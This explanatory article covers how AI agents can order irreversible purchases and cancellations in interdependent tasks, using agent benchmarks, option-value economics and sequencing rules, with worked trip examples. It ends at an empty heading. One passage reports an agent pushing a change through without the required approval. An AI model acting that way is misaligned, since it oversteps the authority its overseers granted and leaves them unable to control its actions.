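# How AI agents should order irreversible steps in tasks with interdependent parts

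## Which steps of a multi-part task are hard to take back?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a search function, a booking system or an email account, that let it act as well as answer questions. People give agents tasks with several parts, such as arranging a trip, changing an order or organising an event. Often the parts are worth little unless all of them succeed, and some are final once the agent pays. The order of the steps then affects how much money the user loses if one part falls through, and how many alternatives are left. Human travellers face the same problem, and much of the theory is older than AI agents.

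### Looking and changing

A read step only looks something up, such as the price of a seat. A write step changes something in the world, such as a booking or a delivery address. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built this division into *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The airline half gives the agent six tools that write to the database and seven that do not. A more recent test of personal assistants, *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), has 51 read tools and 32 write tools. The division is not exact, because even a lookup can leave a trace in an access log, as *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) points out. For most purposes, though, an agent can read as much as it likes without leaving anything to undo.

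Write steps are few, but errors in them hurt an agent's chance of success far more than errors in read steps do. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' runs on τ-bench with a successful run of the same task and counted surplus or missing steps. Write steps made up only 14–18% of the total. Each surplus or missing write step cut the odds of success by 55–96%, depending on the model and the domain, while each surplus or missing read step cut them by at most 19%. Part of that gap comes from τ-bench's grading, which passes a run only if the final database is identical to the correct one. A stray write therefore almost guarantees failure, while a stray read cannot directly cause it.

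### Degrees of reversibility

The write steps that matter for ordering are commitments, which are steps that people can reverse only at a loss or not at all, such as purchases and cancellations. The reversal cost of a commitment includes the fees, lost value and effects on others that result from undoing it.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes. Their "idempotent" class is in effect the read steps, which leave the world unchanged. That leaves three classes of write step:

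- A *reversible* action has an exact inverse. The agent creates a file and can delete it again.
- A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a later step can bring the world to an acceptable state. The agent cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee.
- An *irreversible* action has no such remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that nobody had backed up.

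A step is compensable if a later step, called a compensating action, can offset it without erasing all its effects. Where no compensating action exists, the task may have a pivot step, after which it can only go forward. Companies that handle orders call this the "point of no return". Salesforce's *Change In-Flight Orders* gives the example of a pizza, whose toppings nobody can change after delivery.

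Zhai and colleagues work out what is lost when a user changes their mind halfway through a task and earlier actions conflict with the new wishes. Abandoning a read loses nothing, and undoing a reversible action takes only the effort of its inverse. A compensable action causes some loss that no algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted. After a conflicting irreversible action, nobody can satisfy the new wishes in full. These results follow directly from the definitions, but they mean in practice that later planning cannot recover losses that a different order might have avoided.

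The same paper offers a measure of how much of a task an agent can roll back. The reversibility ratio of a task *T* is

$$\rho(T)=\frac{\text{number of available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible}}{\text{number of available tools}}$$

If an agent has three search tools and three tools for non-refundable purchases, half of its tools are reversible, which gives a ratio of 0.5. In simulated tasks, Zhai and colleagues changed the user's request partway through and let the agent undo its work from the first conflicting commitment onward. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5, and the average grade fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0 to 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25. The average also fell from 3.89 to 3.36 for an agent that knew the final request from the start, so lost reversibility probably explains only part of the drop.

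The ratio's weakness is that it counts tools rather than how often they are used. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* steps with unavoidable reversal costs. That holds only if agents use all their tools about equally often, which they don't. Nearly half of the airline tools in τ-bench write to the database, but Cuadron and colleagues found that only 15.5% of the steps the model Qwen3 took there were writes.

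Larger samples suggest a similar gap. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, gave draft labels to 536 tools and judged 62.1% to have no effect on the outside world and 21.5% to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actual tool calls, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The two figures are not strictly comparable. In the Anthropic study, the company's AI model Claude classified each call, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, so the calls of an agent that books travel would look different.

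A more important limitation for ordering is that the ratio is the same whichever purchase comes first. It also treats a $5 deposit and a $300 flight alike. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale, scoring each step between 0 and 1, with a cancellation fee lowering the score only partly. But a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a single irreversible step brings the whole plan to zero, whatever its price. That makes sense for a safety gate deciding whether to allow an action, but an agent deciding which purchase to make first needs the actual amounts.

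### Reversibility changes with time and with other people

Whether a step is reversible can change over time. In one τ-bench example, a customer booked a basic-economy ticket 21 hours ago, and the airline cancels such tickets only within 24 hours of booking. The agent has three hours left to cancel it.

Real rules set similar time limits. US federal regulations, in eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, require airlines, for at least 24 hours, either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or to allow cancellation without penalty, if the customer books a week or more before departure. If the customer does nothing before the window closes, an unpaid hold lapses and they owe nothing, while a paid reservation stands but they lose the right to cancel it without penalty.

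An agent also can't count on a general right to cancel purchases. A European Parliament summary describes a 14-day right to withdraw from distance purchases in the European Union, subject to exceptions, but this right doesn't cover the main bookings for a typical trip. Article 16(l), in the chapter *Consumer Information and Right of Withdrawal for Distance and Off-Premises Contracts*, excludes accommodation and leisure services for a specific date, such as the hotel and the concert. Most of the directive that grants the right doesn't apply to passenger transport, according to a consultation document from Ireland's Commission for Communications Regulation.

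A step becomes harder to reverse as soon as other people notice it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the step must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An email that someone has read fails the third condition, even if the sender can delete it.

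Researchers disagree about how to classify sent emails. Zhai and colleagues call them compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Anthropic lists emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi also treat deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible. The answer probably depends on the email's content, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a salary list.

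Undoing a step can also cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer edited it afterwards, and restoring the saved copy then erased both edits. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent touched it.

Authorization is even harder to restore. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) separates damage that the available tools cannot undo, such as a deletion or a sent message, from acts that are irreversible because nobody had approved them. An agent that pushes a change through without the required approval can reset the database field afterwards, but it will still have acted without approval.

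So a tool's name is a poor guide to reversibility. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. An agent has to check both in each case, and again if time has passed.

### Three ways in which parts depend on each other

Multi-part tasks are difficult because their parts are linked, so the agent can't decide on each one separately. These links come in different kinds.

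A bundle is a set of parts that is worth much more complete than incomplete, such as a concert ticket and a flight to the concert's city. The agent could buy the two in either order, but their values are linked because the flight is worth little without the concert to someone traveling to hear it.

In other cases a step needs information from an earlier one, so an error in the earlier step carries over to the later one. For example, the agent cannot choose the hotel nights until it knows when the flight lands. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of agents that run computer commands, describes "silent" failures, in which an action appears to succeed but does something other than intended, and every later step builds on the mistake. Similarly, a wrong arrival date would lead the agent to make a valid booking for the wrong night.

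Finally, a step can change what is allowed later. The shop in τ-bench lets a customer modify or cancel a pending order only once. If the customer wants a different item and a new delivery address, an agent that changes the item first can no longer update the address. The agent has reached a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. *NOMOS* (2026) reports this error in agents' transcripts from a later version of the benchmark, and *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) gives a similar case in which the early write caused the whole task to fail.

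Dead ends of this kind are hard to notice because each step looks fine when the agent takes it. The customer asked for the new item, and the shop's rules permitted the change. Sometimes no sequence of steps works. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) includes a test task in which the customer wants to modify an item and keep the order cancellable, and the right response is to identify the conflict and change nothing.

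### A trip in three parts

A small example makes these ideas easier to calculate with. A user wants to attend an event in another city. The complete trip is worth $1,000 to them, and anything less than the complete trip is worth nothing. The agent needs three things, all non-refundable:

| Part | Price | Chance that the agent can still buy it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Event ticket | $200 | 0.6 |
| Hotel room | $150 | 0.8 |
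| Flight | $300 | 0.9 |

The chances are independent, so finding a hotel room is no evidence about whether the flight is available. In the basic version, the agent learns whether a part is available only by trying to buy it, and a failed attempt costs nothing. If all three purchases succeed, the user spends $650 for a net gain of $350.

If some purchases in a bundle fail, the agent may be left with a stranded cost, which is the money it spent on the incomplete bundle, less any refunds. An agent that buys the flight and the hotel room and then finds the event sold out has a stranded cost of $450. The trip is then in partial fulfilment, meaning that some parts are done and others have failed. Finding the best order of purchases takes calculation and requires more information than the prices alone.

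Regret is a useful standard for comparing plans because it does not depend on luck. It is the expected value of the best available plan minus the expected value of the plan the agent followed, where expected value is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that loses $200 while following the best plan has no regret in this sense, and one that follows a bad plan can have a lot of regret even if it gets everything it wanted.

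### How such tasks go wrong

An agent commits too early when it buys before it knows enough. It might pay for the flight while the event is still in doubt, or act on stale information. An early commitment gives up option value, the expected gain from keeping a choice open until the agent knows more. The usual benchmarks can miss this error. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that they count an irreversible payment as correct if it satisfies the task, even if the information behind it later proves out of date.

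An agent can also commit too late. The last ticket may sell while it compares hotels, or a free-cancellation window may close while it waits for one more confirmation. Avoiding every risky step would keep the agent from losing money on a booking that turns out to be useless, but it would also fail to get anyone to the event.

Exchanges carry a different risk, which is that the agent gives up the old item before securing the new one. The τ-bench customer with the basic-economy ticket wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The airline does not allow changes to that fare, so the agent must cancel and rebook. If it cancels first and the new flight turns out to be full, the customer has lost a usable ticket and has no replacement. Some current agents make the mistake of canceling first. Booking the new flight first avoids this problem, but the customer may have to pay for both flights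 if the cancellation then fails.

An agent can also stop halfway, leaving the user with a room in a city they have no way to reach. Sometimes it does not know that it has stopped halfway. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests agents on cases where the reply to an action does not show whether the change happened. An agent that tries again after such a reply may buy the same seat twice, and an agent that assumes success may pay for a hotel with no flight to get there. Looking up the booking first takes one read step and would usually settle the question.

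## When is it better to wait than to commit?

An agent that finds a suitable flight can buy it at once or wait until it knows more. Because it can often buy later, it needs to compare buying now with waiting. If it only checks whether the purchase is worth more to the user, on average, than it costs, it is comparing buying now with never buying.

### A flight today or next week

Suppose the user from the three-part trip can travel only if their employer approves the leave. They will find out next week, and the chance of approval is 0.5. The event ticket and the hotel room will certainly still be available, so the agent can wait to book both until it has the flight. The complete trip is worth $1,000 and the ticket and room together cost $350, so the flight is worth $650 if the user can travel. The flight costs $300 today and $360 next week, and neither fare is refundable.

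If the agent buys today, the expected value in dollars is

$$0.5 \times 650 - 300 = 25.$$

If it waits, it pays only if the trip goes ahead:

$$0.5 \times (650 - 360) = 145.$$

Suppose an agent can buy a nonrefundable ticket for $300 today or for $360 later, and there is a 50% chance that the trip falls through. Waiting saves $300 if the trip falls through, an average gain of $150, and costs an extra $60 if it goes ahead, an average loss of $30. Waiting is therefore worth $120 more on average, even though buying today looks worthwhile on its own.

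The same comparison works for any prices. Let *p* be the chance that the trip goes ahead, *V* its value before the airfare, *c*₀ today's fare and *c*₁ the later fare. Waiting is better if

$$p(V-c_1) > pV-c_0, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad c_1 < \frac{c_0}{p}.$$

The limit here is 300/0.5 = $600, so buying today is better only if the fare will more than double within a week. The limit doesn't depend on *V* because the user takes the trip in the same cases under either plan. This helps an agent, which can look up fares much more easily than it can find out what a trip is worth to someone. If *V* is so low that buying today loses money on average, waiting is better whatever happens to the fare, because the user can still stay at home.

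### Where the idea comes from

Economists developed this reasoning for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a wild area now or later but can never restore it. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the benefits of preservation should put extra value on leaving the area alone for now, even if the planner does not mind risk. In the same year, Claude Henry described an "irreversibility effect", in which planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose irreversible projects too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other analysts made that substitution.

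Fisher writes the extra value as a difference between two averages. If *A* and *B* are the future benefits of preserving and developing the land, and both depend on news that has yet to arrive, the option value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,B)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[A],\,\mathbb{E}[B]\big).$$

A planner who chooses after the news gets the average on the left, and one who chooses before the news gets the average on the right. The difference is never negative, because a planner who hears the news can ignore it, but it can be zero. The OECD notes that uncertainty and irreversibility are not enough to justify waiting without an opportunity to learn. If the employer in the flight example will not decide until the day of departure, waiting a week only adds $60 to the fare, and the agent should buy today.

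How large can the value of waiting be? McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked this out for a firm that can pay a fixed cost *I* at any time for a project whose value drifts up and down at random. Investing today and investing tomorrow are mutually exclusive, they point out, so the firm should choose whichever is worth more, and a positive value today does not settle that. The firm should wait until the project's value reaches

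$$V^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)+\alpha\beta=r.$$

In this equation, α is the project's expected growth rate, σ² is the variance of that growth, *r* is the interest rate, and β is the positive solution. With no expected growth, and with variance and interest rate both at 0.02 a year, β is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A variance of 0.02 means typical swings of about 14% a year, less than the stock market's. If the firm expects the project to lose 5% of its value each year, the required ratio of value to cost falls from 2 to 1.2, and at 25% a year it falls to 1.04. In the 1986 journal version, McDonald and Siegel allow for risk-averse investors and still find that waiting for a ratio of two can be best.

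Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this work together in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, and their 1995 paper *The New Option View of Investment* is a short introduction. They treat an investment opportunity like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. Investing uses up that right, so the right's value is part of the cost. Fisher retells their example of a factory that costs $1,000 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and the price will then move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal chances. At 10% interest, building today has an expected profit of $100, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $295.

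Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that this option value and the one from environmental economics measure different things, although Fisher argues that they are equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's quantity is the value of the news to someone who has already decided not to buy today. For the flight, that is the full $145, because buying later without the news would lose $35 on average. An agent deciding whether to buy today needs Dixit and Pindyck's quantity, which subtracts the $25 that buying today would have earned and comes to $120.

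### What waiting can cost

If the flight sells out while the agent waits, the user gets nothing, so waiting is worth $145 multiplied by the chance that a seat remains. Buying today is worth $25, so waiting is better if that chance is above 25/145, or about 17%.

This is a wide margin, but it depends on the even odds that the trip goes ahead. The margin shrinks quickly as the trip becomes more certain:

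| Chance that the trip goes ahead | Value of buying today | Value of waiting if seats remain | Waiting wins if the later fare is below | Waiting wins at $360 if the chance of selling out is below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | $25 | $145 | $600 | 83% |
| 0.6 | $90 | $174 | $500 | 48% |
| 0.7 | $155 | $203 | $429 | 24% |
| 0.8 | $220 | $232 | $375 | 5% |
| 0.9 | $285 | $261 | $333 | never |

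At 0.8, even a small risk of losing the seat justifies buying it, so an agent that overestimates the uncertainty can make a serious mistake by waiting.

The agent also needs to estimate the chance that the flight will sell out if the trip goes ahead, which may differ from the usual rate for the route. An employer's decision about one person's leave doesn't affect demand for the flight, but if the user is waiting to hear whether a concert will take place, so are thousands of other fans, who will look for seats once the organiser confirms it. The flight is then most likely to sell out or become expensive when the user needs it. An agent that relies on the usual sell-out rate would wait too often.

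McDonald and Siegel treat a vanishing opportunity in a similar way. If the project's value can suddenly drop to zero, the firm adds the yearly chance of this happening to the interest rate. In the example above, where the firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost, a 10% yearly chance of losing the project raises β from 2 to 4, so the firm should invest as soon as the project is worth a third more than it costs.

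Sometimes the agent can get the information only by acting. Suppose the traveller doesn't know whether they will get a place at a conference, but can find out today by paying a non-refundable $20 application fee. The agent could then buy at the lower fare, which makes the plan worth 0.5 × (650 − 300) = $175, or $155 after the fee. That is better than waiting a week for the free answer, even though the fee is irreversible. Finding out today would be worth a fee of up to $30.

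In *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026), an investor buys into a project in equal stages without knowing whether it is good or bad. Each purchase immediately reveals more of the project's history. The investor does best to make each purchase once their confidence that the project is good passes a threshold. The last purchase is justified only by its own expected return, while earlier ones also provide information that improves later decisions. With several stages, the investor has to work backwards from the last one, a method that planning programs also use.

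*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the same logic to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Tewari works for an investment firm, and the paper's result comes from a simple two-period model rather than from data. In that model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. More uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and the pilot, so a company can't choose between them based on uncertainty alone. Similarly, the conference fee is worth paying because it settles the question for the traveller, which the far more expensive non-refundable flight does not do.

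### When a series of decisions is not an option

Business researchers call this kind of choice a "real option" when it arises outside financial markets. Sakhartov (2026), in *Real options theory*, defines it as a firm's opportunity to adjust an initial investment later, at its own discretion. The idea became popular in management because it could justify small, exploratory investments that looked unprofitable by themselves.

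Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, warn that a series of decisions is not an option just because each can depend on the last. The holder of a stock option watches a share price that everyone can see and the holder cannot influence, and the option expires on a fixed date. By contrast, a firm developing a new technology learns mostly from its own efforts and can always try another design or market, so no single failure proves that the project cannot succeed. Managers whose careers depend on the project also have reasons to continue. At one firm Adner and Levinthal spoke to, people used "death row" for projects the company had agreed to end but kept reprieving.

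The value of an option comes from being able to walk away. In the flight example, waiting is worth $145 only if the agent doesn't buy when the trip is off. If next week's news is vague and the user has the agent buy the $360 flight regardless, the plan is worth 0.5 × 650 − 360 = −$35, and buying today would have been better. Adner and Levinthal suggest setting deadlines and criteria for abandonment in advance, though they acknowledge that a firm that sticks to its criteria may discard useful discoveries.

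McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, replied that this definition is too narrow. A firm can also delay a project, change its scale or redirect it, and they saw option value wherever an investment creates future choices and privileged access to the results. They added that criteria fixed at the start reflect only what the firm knew then. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, were more optimistic about managers' biases, and suggested that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter them. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, responded that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as merely a problem of implementation. *Deepening the real options debate*, a later review that defends the theory, says that the exchange left the impression that real options had lost, and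 that their use in management research then began to stagnate.

Much of this dispute is about a word, but the warning about abandonment seems right, and it separates two kinds of task. The flight meets even the narrow definition because the employer's answer arrives on a known date, the agent can't affect it, and a no is final. Finding a venue for a party is different, because another search might always find one. It would help if the agent and the user agreed on a cut-off at the start, such as dropping the plan if no venue has accepted by Friday.

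### Paying too much for open options

People often hold on to options that are worth very little. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game in which three doors led to three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a few cents. Clicking another door moved the player to that room but paid nothing, so every switch cost one payment. For some players, all the doors stayed open. For others, each click shrank the unused doors by a fifteenth of their original width, and a room ignored for 15 clicks disappeared.

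In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players with shrinking doors switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed open. The players with shrinking doors gave up 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, compared with 8% for the others. Shin and Ariely point out that the extra switching doesn't yet show a mistake, because players didn't know the rooms were equally good and had to switch to find out.

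A second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks, dealt with that objection. Some players practised first, and others learned in advance that the rooms had the same average. They switched somewhat less overall, but shrinking doors still had about the same effect. Across all groups, players with shrinking doors first gave up on a room at click 27 on average, compared with click 10 when the doors stayed open. Some of them entered a room, clicked once and went straight back, which cost them two payments for one new observation.

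In a third experiment, with 86 people, some players also paid a visible 3-cent charge for each switch. Shrinking doors still led to more switching (13.3 switches against 5.4). Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of switching, but their own list of payoffs gives an average of 10 cents a click for this experiment. The true increase was probably closer to 30%, which makes the test weaker than their description suggests.

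The fourth experiment, with 91 people, tested why players behave this way. Some could bring back a vanished door for free, so they lost nothing by letting it go. They still switched 10.4 times on average, against 6.1 for players whose doors never shrank. Shin and Ariely conclude that people's dislike of seeing an option disappear matters more than any wish for flexibility. The sums were small, about $3 per game in the first experiment, so the percentages may not apply to someone choosing a $300 flight.

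Keeping options open can also be sensible. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) repeated the game with 63 students and put a slot machine in each of the three rooms. Players again switched rooms more when unused rooms could close (8.9 switches) than when they could not (5.5). The difference was much larger when players believed that a machine would pay less the longer they used it, which is when an alternative would be most useful. Neth and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors with nine options, in which people gave up the worse ones more readily when the differences were easier to see. An agent might similarly help a user by showing the price of a backup hotel alongside the chance that they will need it.

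## In what order should the parts be bought?

In the three-part trip, the order in which the agent buys the parts affects how much the user has already spent when a part turns out to be unavailable. It doesn't affect the chance of getting all three, which is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432.

### Free look-ups first

Read steps should come before any purchase, because they cost nothing and can prevent a stranded cost. If the agent could reliably look up whether each part was available, it would buy all three or none, for an average gain of 0.432 × $350 = $151.20. Without look-ups, the best order of purchases gains $110.40 on average and the worst loses $32.40.

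Real look-ups are less reliable, since someone else can take the room before the agent pays. Suppose everything looks available, and the chances of getting the ticket, room and flight rise to 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. The expected stranded cost is then about $7 in the best order and $28 in the worst, so the order still matters, but much less money depends on it.

Some look-ups take time or cost money. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) models this with a prize hidden in one of several boxes. An agent can check a box, which shrinks its eventual reward by a fixed percentage, or commit to a box based on what it already knows. If there are two boxes and the first has a 70% chance of holding the prize, one check reveals where the prize is, so checking is better if it shrinks the reward by less than 30%.

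### The rule for an all-or-nothing bundle

Suppose the agent pays only for parts it obtains, it stops at the first failure, and its chance of obtaining each part is independent of the others. Let *L* be the loss if a part is stranded (its price minus any refund) and *p* the chance of obtaining it.

Take two parts, *i* and *j*, that are next to each other in the plan, and let *A* be the chance that the agent obtains everything before them. If it tries *i* first, the average amount it puts into these two parts is

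$$A\,(p_iL_i+p_ip_jL_j),$$

and if it tries *j* first, the amount is

$$A\,(p_jL_j+p_ip_jL_i).$$

Swapping the two changes nothing else. The agent has already tried the earlier parts, and it reaches the later ones only if it gets both *i* and *j*. A completed trip also costs the same either way, so any difference between the two amounts is a difference in stranded cost. Part *i* should therefore go first if

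$$p_iL_i(1-p_j)<p_jL_j(1-p_i), \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L_i\,p_i}{1-p_i}<\frac{L_j\,p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

Swapping any two neighbouring parts that are in the wrong order lowers the expected loss, so the best plan is to buy the parts in increasing order of *Lp*/(1 − *p*). A part that the agent is certain to get goes last, because buying it early can only add to the loss.

*Search and Rescue in the Face of Uncertain Threats* (Lidbetter, 2019) uses the same swapping argument for a rescue team that may be trapped at any place it searches. The team wants to maximise its chance of success, so it starts with the highest value. Lidbetter notes that the order reverses when the aim is to minimise a cost.

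For the trip, the values are 200 × 0.6/0.4 = 300 for the ticket, 150 × 0.8/0.2 = 600 for the hotel and 300 × 0.9/0.1 = 2,700 for the flight. The agent should buy the ticket, then the hotel room, then the flight. There is a 0.12 chance that it gets the ticket but no room, which strands $200, and a 0.048 chance that it gets both but no flight, which strands $350. The expected stranded cost is $24 + $16.80 = $40.80. With only six possible orders, it is easy to check them all:

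| Order | Expected stranded cost | Expected net value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ticket, hotel, flight | $40.80 | +$110.40 |
| Hotel, ticket, flight | $64.80 | +$86.40 |
| Ticket, flight, hotel | $66.00 | +$85.20 |
| Hotel, flight, ticket | $141.60 | +$9.60 |
| Flight, ticket, hotel | $162.00 | −$10.80 |
| Flight, hotel, ticket | $183.60 | −$32.40 |

Buying the flight first and the ticket last gives a regret of $142.80. Many people would probably choose that order, because flights are expensive and feel urgent. Buying the cheapest part first lowers the regret to $24.

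Buying the least certain part first gives the right order here, but not always. For example, a $300 part that the agent has a 0.6 chance of getting has a value of 450, and a $20 part with a 0.9 chance has a value of 180. The agent should therefore buy the $20 part first, even though that part is the more certain one. That order has an expected stranded cost of $7.20, compared with $18 for the reverse.

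The rule doesn't include the value of the trip, so the agent can choose the order without knowing how much the user values it. The agent does need that value to decide whether to start. Buying in the best order is worthwhile if the user values the trip at more than about $744, compared with $1,075 for the worst order.

The agent can also use rough estimates of availability. If the other figures are right, it should buy the ticket first as long as the ticket's chance of being available is below 0.75, so it doesn't need to know whether that chance is 0.5 or 0.7.

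### Tests and alternatives

The rule is closely related to an older one for testing. Suppose an engineer must check whether every component of a machine works, and can stop at the first one that doesn't. Each test costs *c* whether or not the component passes. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) explains that the engineer minimizes the average cost by running the tests in increasing order of *c*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane found the testing rule independently between 1960 and 1969.

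The bundle rule is the testing rule with *pL* in place of *c*. If the agent pays *L* only when it obtains a part, an attempt costs *pL* on average.

The best order depends on whether the agent pays only on success or pays for each attempt. Suppose a bundle needs a $100 festival pass, with a 0.2 chance of success, and a $50 hostel bed, with a 0.5 chance. The agent should first try the part with the lower ratio of expected payment to chance of failure. If the agent pays only on success, the ratio is 25 for the pass and 50 for the bed, so the pass goes first. If each seller instead charges the full price as a non-refundable application fee, the ratios are 125 and 100, so the bed goes first.

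A different rule applies when any one of several options would do, because the agent can stop at the first success instead of the first failure. If every attempt costs money, the agent should try the option with the lowest *c*/*p* first, according to Ünlüyurt's review. If failed attempts are free and the options are equally good, it should try the cheapest first.

Often the options are not equally good, and the agent has to pay to find out how good each one is. Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979 with a story about Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Opening one costs *c* and reveals a prize of value *v*, and Pandora can keep only one prize. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the solution in terms of a "reservation value" σ for each box, which solves

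$$c=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-\sigma,0)\big].$$

Each box has a value σ such that, if Pandora already had a prize worth σ, her expected gain from opening the box would equal the cost of opening it. She should open the boxes in order from highest σ to lowest, and stop once her best prize so far is worth more than the σ of every unopened box.

Checking options in order of reservation value can mean starting with one that is worse on average. Suppose a traveller must choose between two hotels, and it costs $5 per hotel to find out what a stay would be worth after its price. The first is equally likely to be worth $40 or $60. The second has a 25% chance of being worth $120 and is otherwise worth nothing. The first is better on average, but its reservation value is $50 and the second's is $100. Checking the second hotel first gives an expected net value of $58.75, against $57.50 for starting with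 the first. It does better because the traveller can stop searching if the second hotel is worth $120, and loses only $5 if it is worth nothing.

The four rules make different assumptions about payment and stopping:

| Problem | The agent pays for | It stops when | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing bundle | parts it obtains | a part fails | lowest *Lp*/(1 − *p*) |
| Tests that must all pass | every test | a test fails | lowest *c*/(1 − *p*) |
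| Equally good alternatives | every attempt | an attempt succeeds | lowest *c*/*p* |
| Pandora's boxes | every box it opens | the best prize beats every remaining σ | highest σ |

All four assume that the options are independent. Weitzman's rule also assumes that Pandora can go back to a prize found earlier, but a traveller often can't, because a good room may be gone by the time they have looked at the next hotel.

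Travel planning often involves both parts that are needed together and parts that are alternatives. *RoxyBot-06* (2014) describes a program for the Trading Agent Competition, in which simulated travel agents buy the parts of their clients' trips in separate auctions. A client needs both a flight and a hotel, but can attend only one of two events held at the same time. An agent has to determine which relationship applies before it can choose a rule for ordering the purchases.

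### Where the bundle rule breaks

Some parts have to come before others. Suppose the organiser sells the event ticket only to people who already have a flight, and the hotel's chance is now 0.9, which gives it a value of 1,350. The agent then has to start with either the flight or the hotel room. If it picks the one with the lower value, it buys the room first, for an expected stranded cost of $159.30. Buying the flight, then the ticket, then the room lowers that to $135. Starting with the flight is better despite its higher value because the agent finds out sooner whether it can get the ticket.

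One solution is to treat the flight and ticket as a single unit. The agent spends an average of 0.9 × 300 + 0.54 × 200 = $378 on the pair and has a 0.54 chance of getting both. Dividing 378 by 0.46, the chance of not getting both, gives about 822, which correctly puts the pair ahead of the hotel. Methods like this work when the restrictions form simple chains or branches, and *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) extends Weitzman's rule to branching restrictions. Ünlüyurt reports that the testing problem is NP-complete with arbitrary restrictions, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

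The availability of one part can also depend on that of another. Suppose the hotel has a room whenever the event still has tickets, but only half the time when the event has sold out. The overall chance of getting a room is still 0.8, so the original values are unchanged. But once the agent has the ticket, it knows it can get a room, so it should book the room last. Buying the flight second reduces the expected stranded cost from $21 to $12.

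The agent should therefore update its estimates after every purchase. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) recalculates the reservation values in Pandora's problem each time a box is opened. But updating may not be enough to find the best order. Ünlüyurt notes that the testing problem is NP-complete when results can depend on each other in any way, although a known method keeps the expected cost within four times the minimum.

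Substitutes change the calculation because one failure no longer ends the trip. Suppose a second hotel has a 0.9 chance of having a room, at $220. If the agent tries it only when the first hotel is full, the chance of finding a room at either hotel rises to 0.98. The agent spends an average of 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 220 = $159.60 on a room, so the value for the room is now 159.60/0.02 = 7,980. This is higher than the flight's 2,700, so the agent should now book the flight first.

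The rule also fails if an incomplete bundle is still worth something. Suppose the user values the trip without the event at $600. The ticket then adds only $400, and the agent can continue without it if it is sold out. The best order becomes hotel, flight, ticket, with an expected net value of $182.40. Trying to buy the ticket first, and continuing without it if necessary, gives only $148.80, because the agent may buy the ticket and then fail to get a room or a flight.

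Choosing which optional parts to include can be harder than ordering them. *The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem* (Agnetis, Leus and colleagues, 2025) studies a machine that may break down permanently during any job. Each selected job has a set-up cost, and each completed job earns a reward. Once the jobs are chosen, a simple rule gives the best order, but the paper proves that choosing them is NP-hard. In its three-job example, adding the most profitable job at each step gives an expected profit of 0.103, while the best pair gives 0.113.

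Most trips have few parts. Six parts have only 720 possible orders, and a short program can evaluate them all while accounting for the restrictions and linked chances. Estimating those chances is harder for an agent than comparing the orders.

### Prices that move while the agent works

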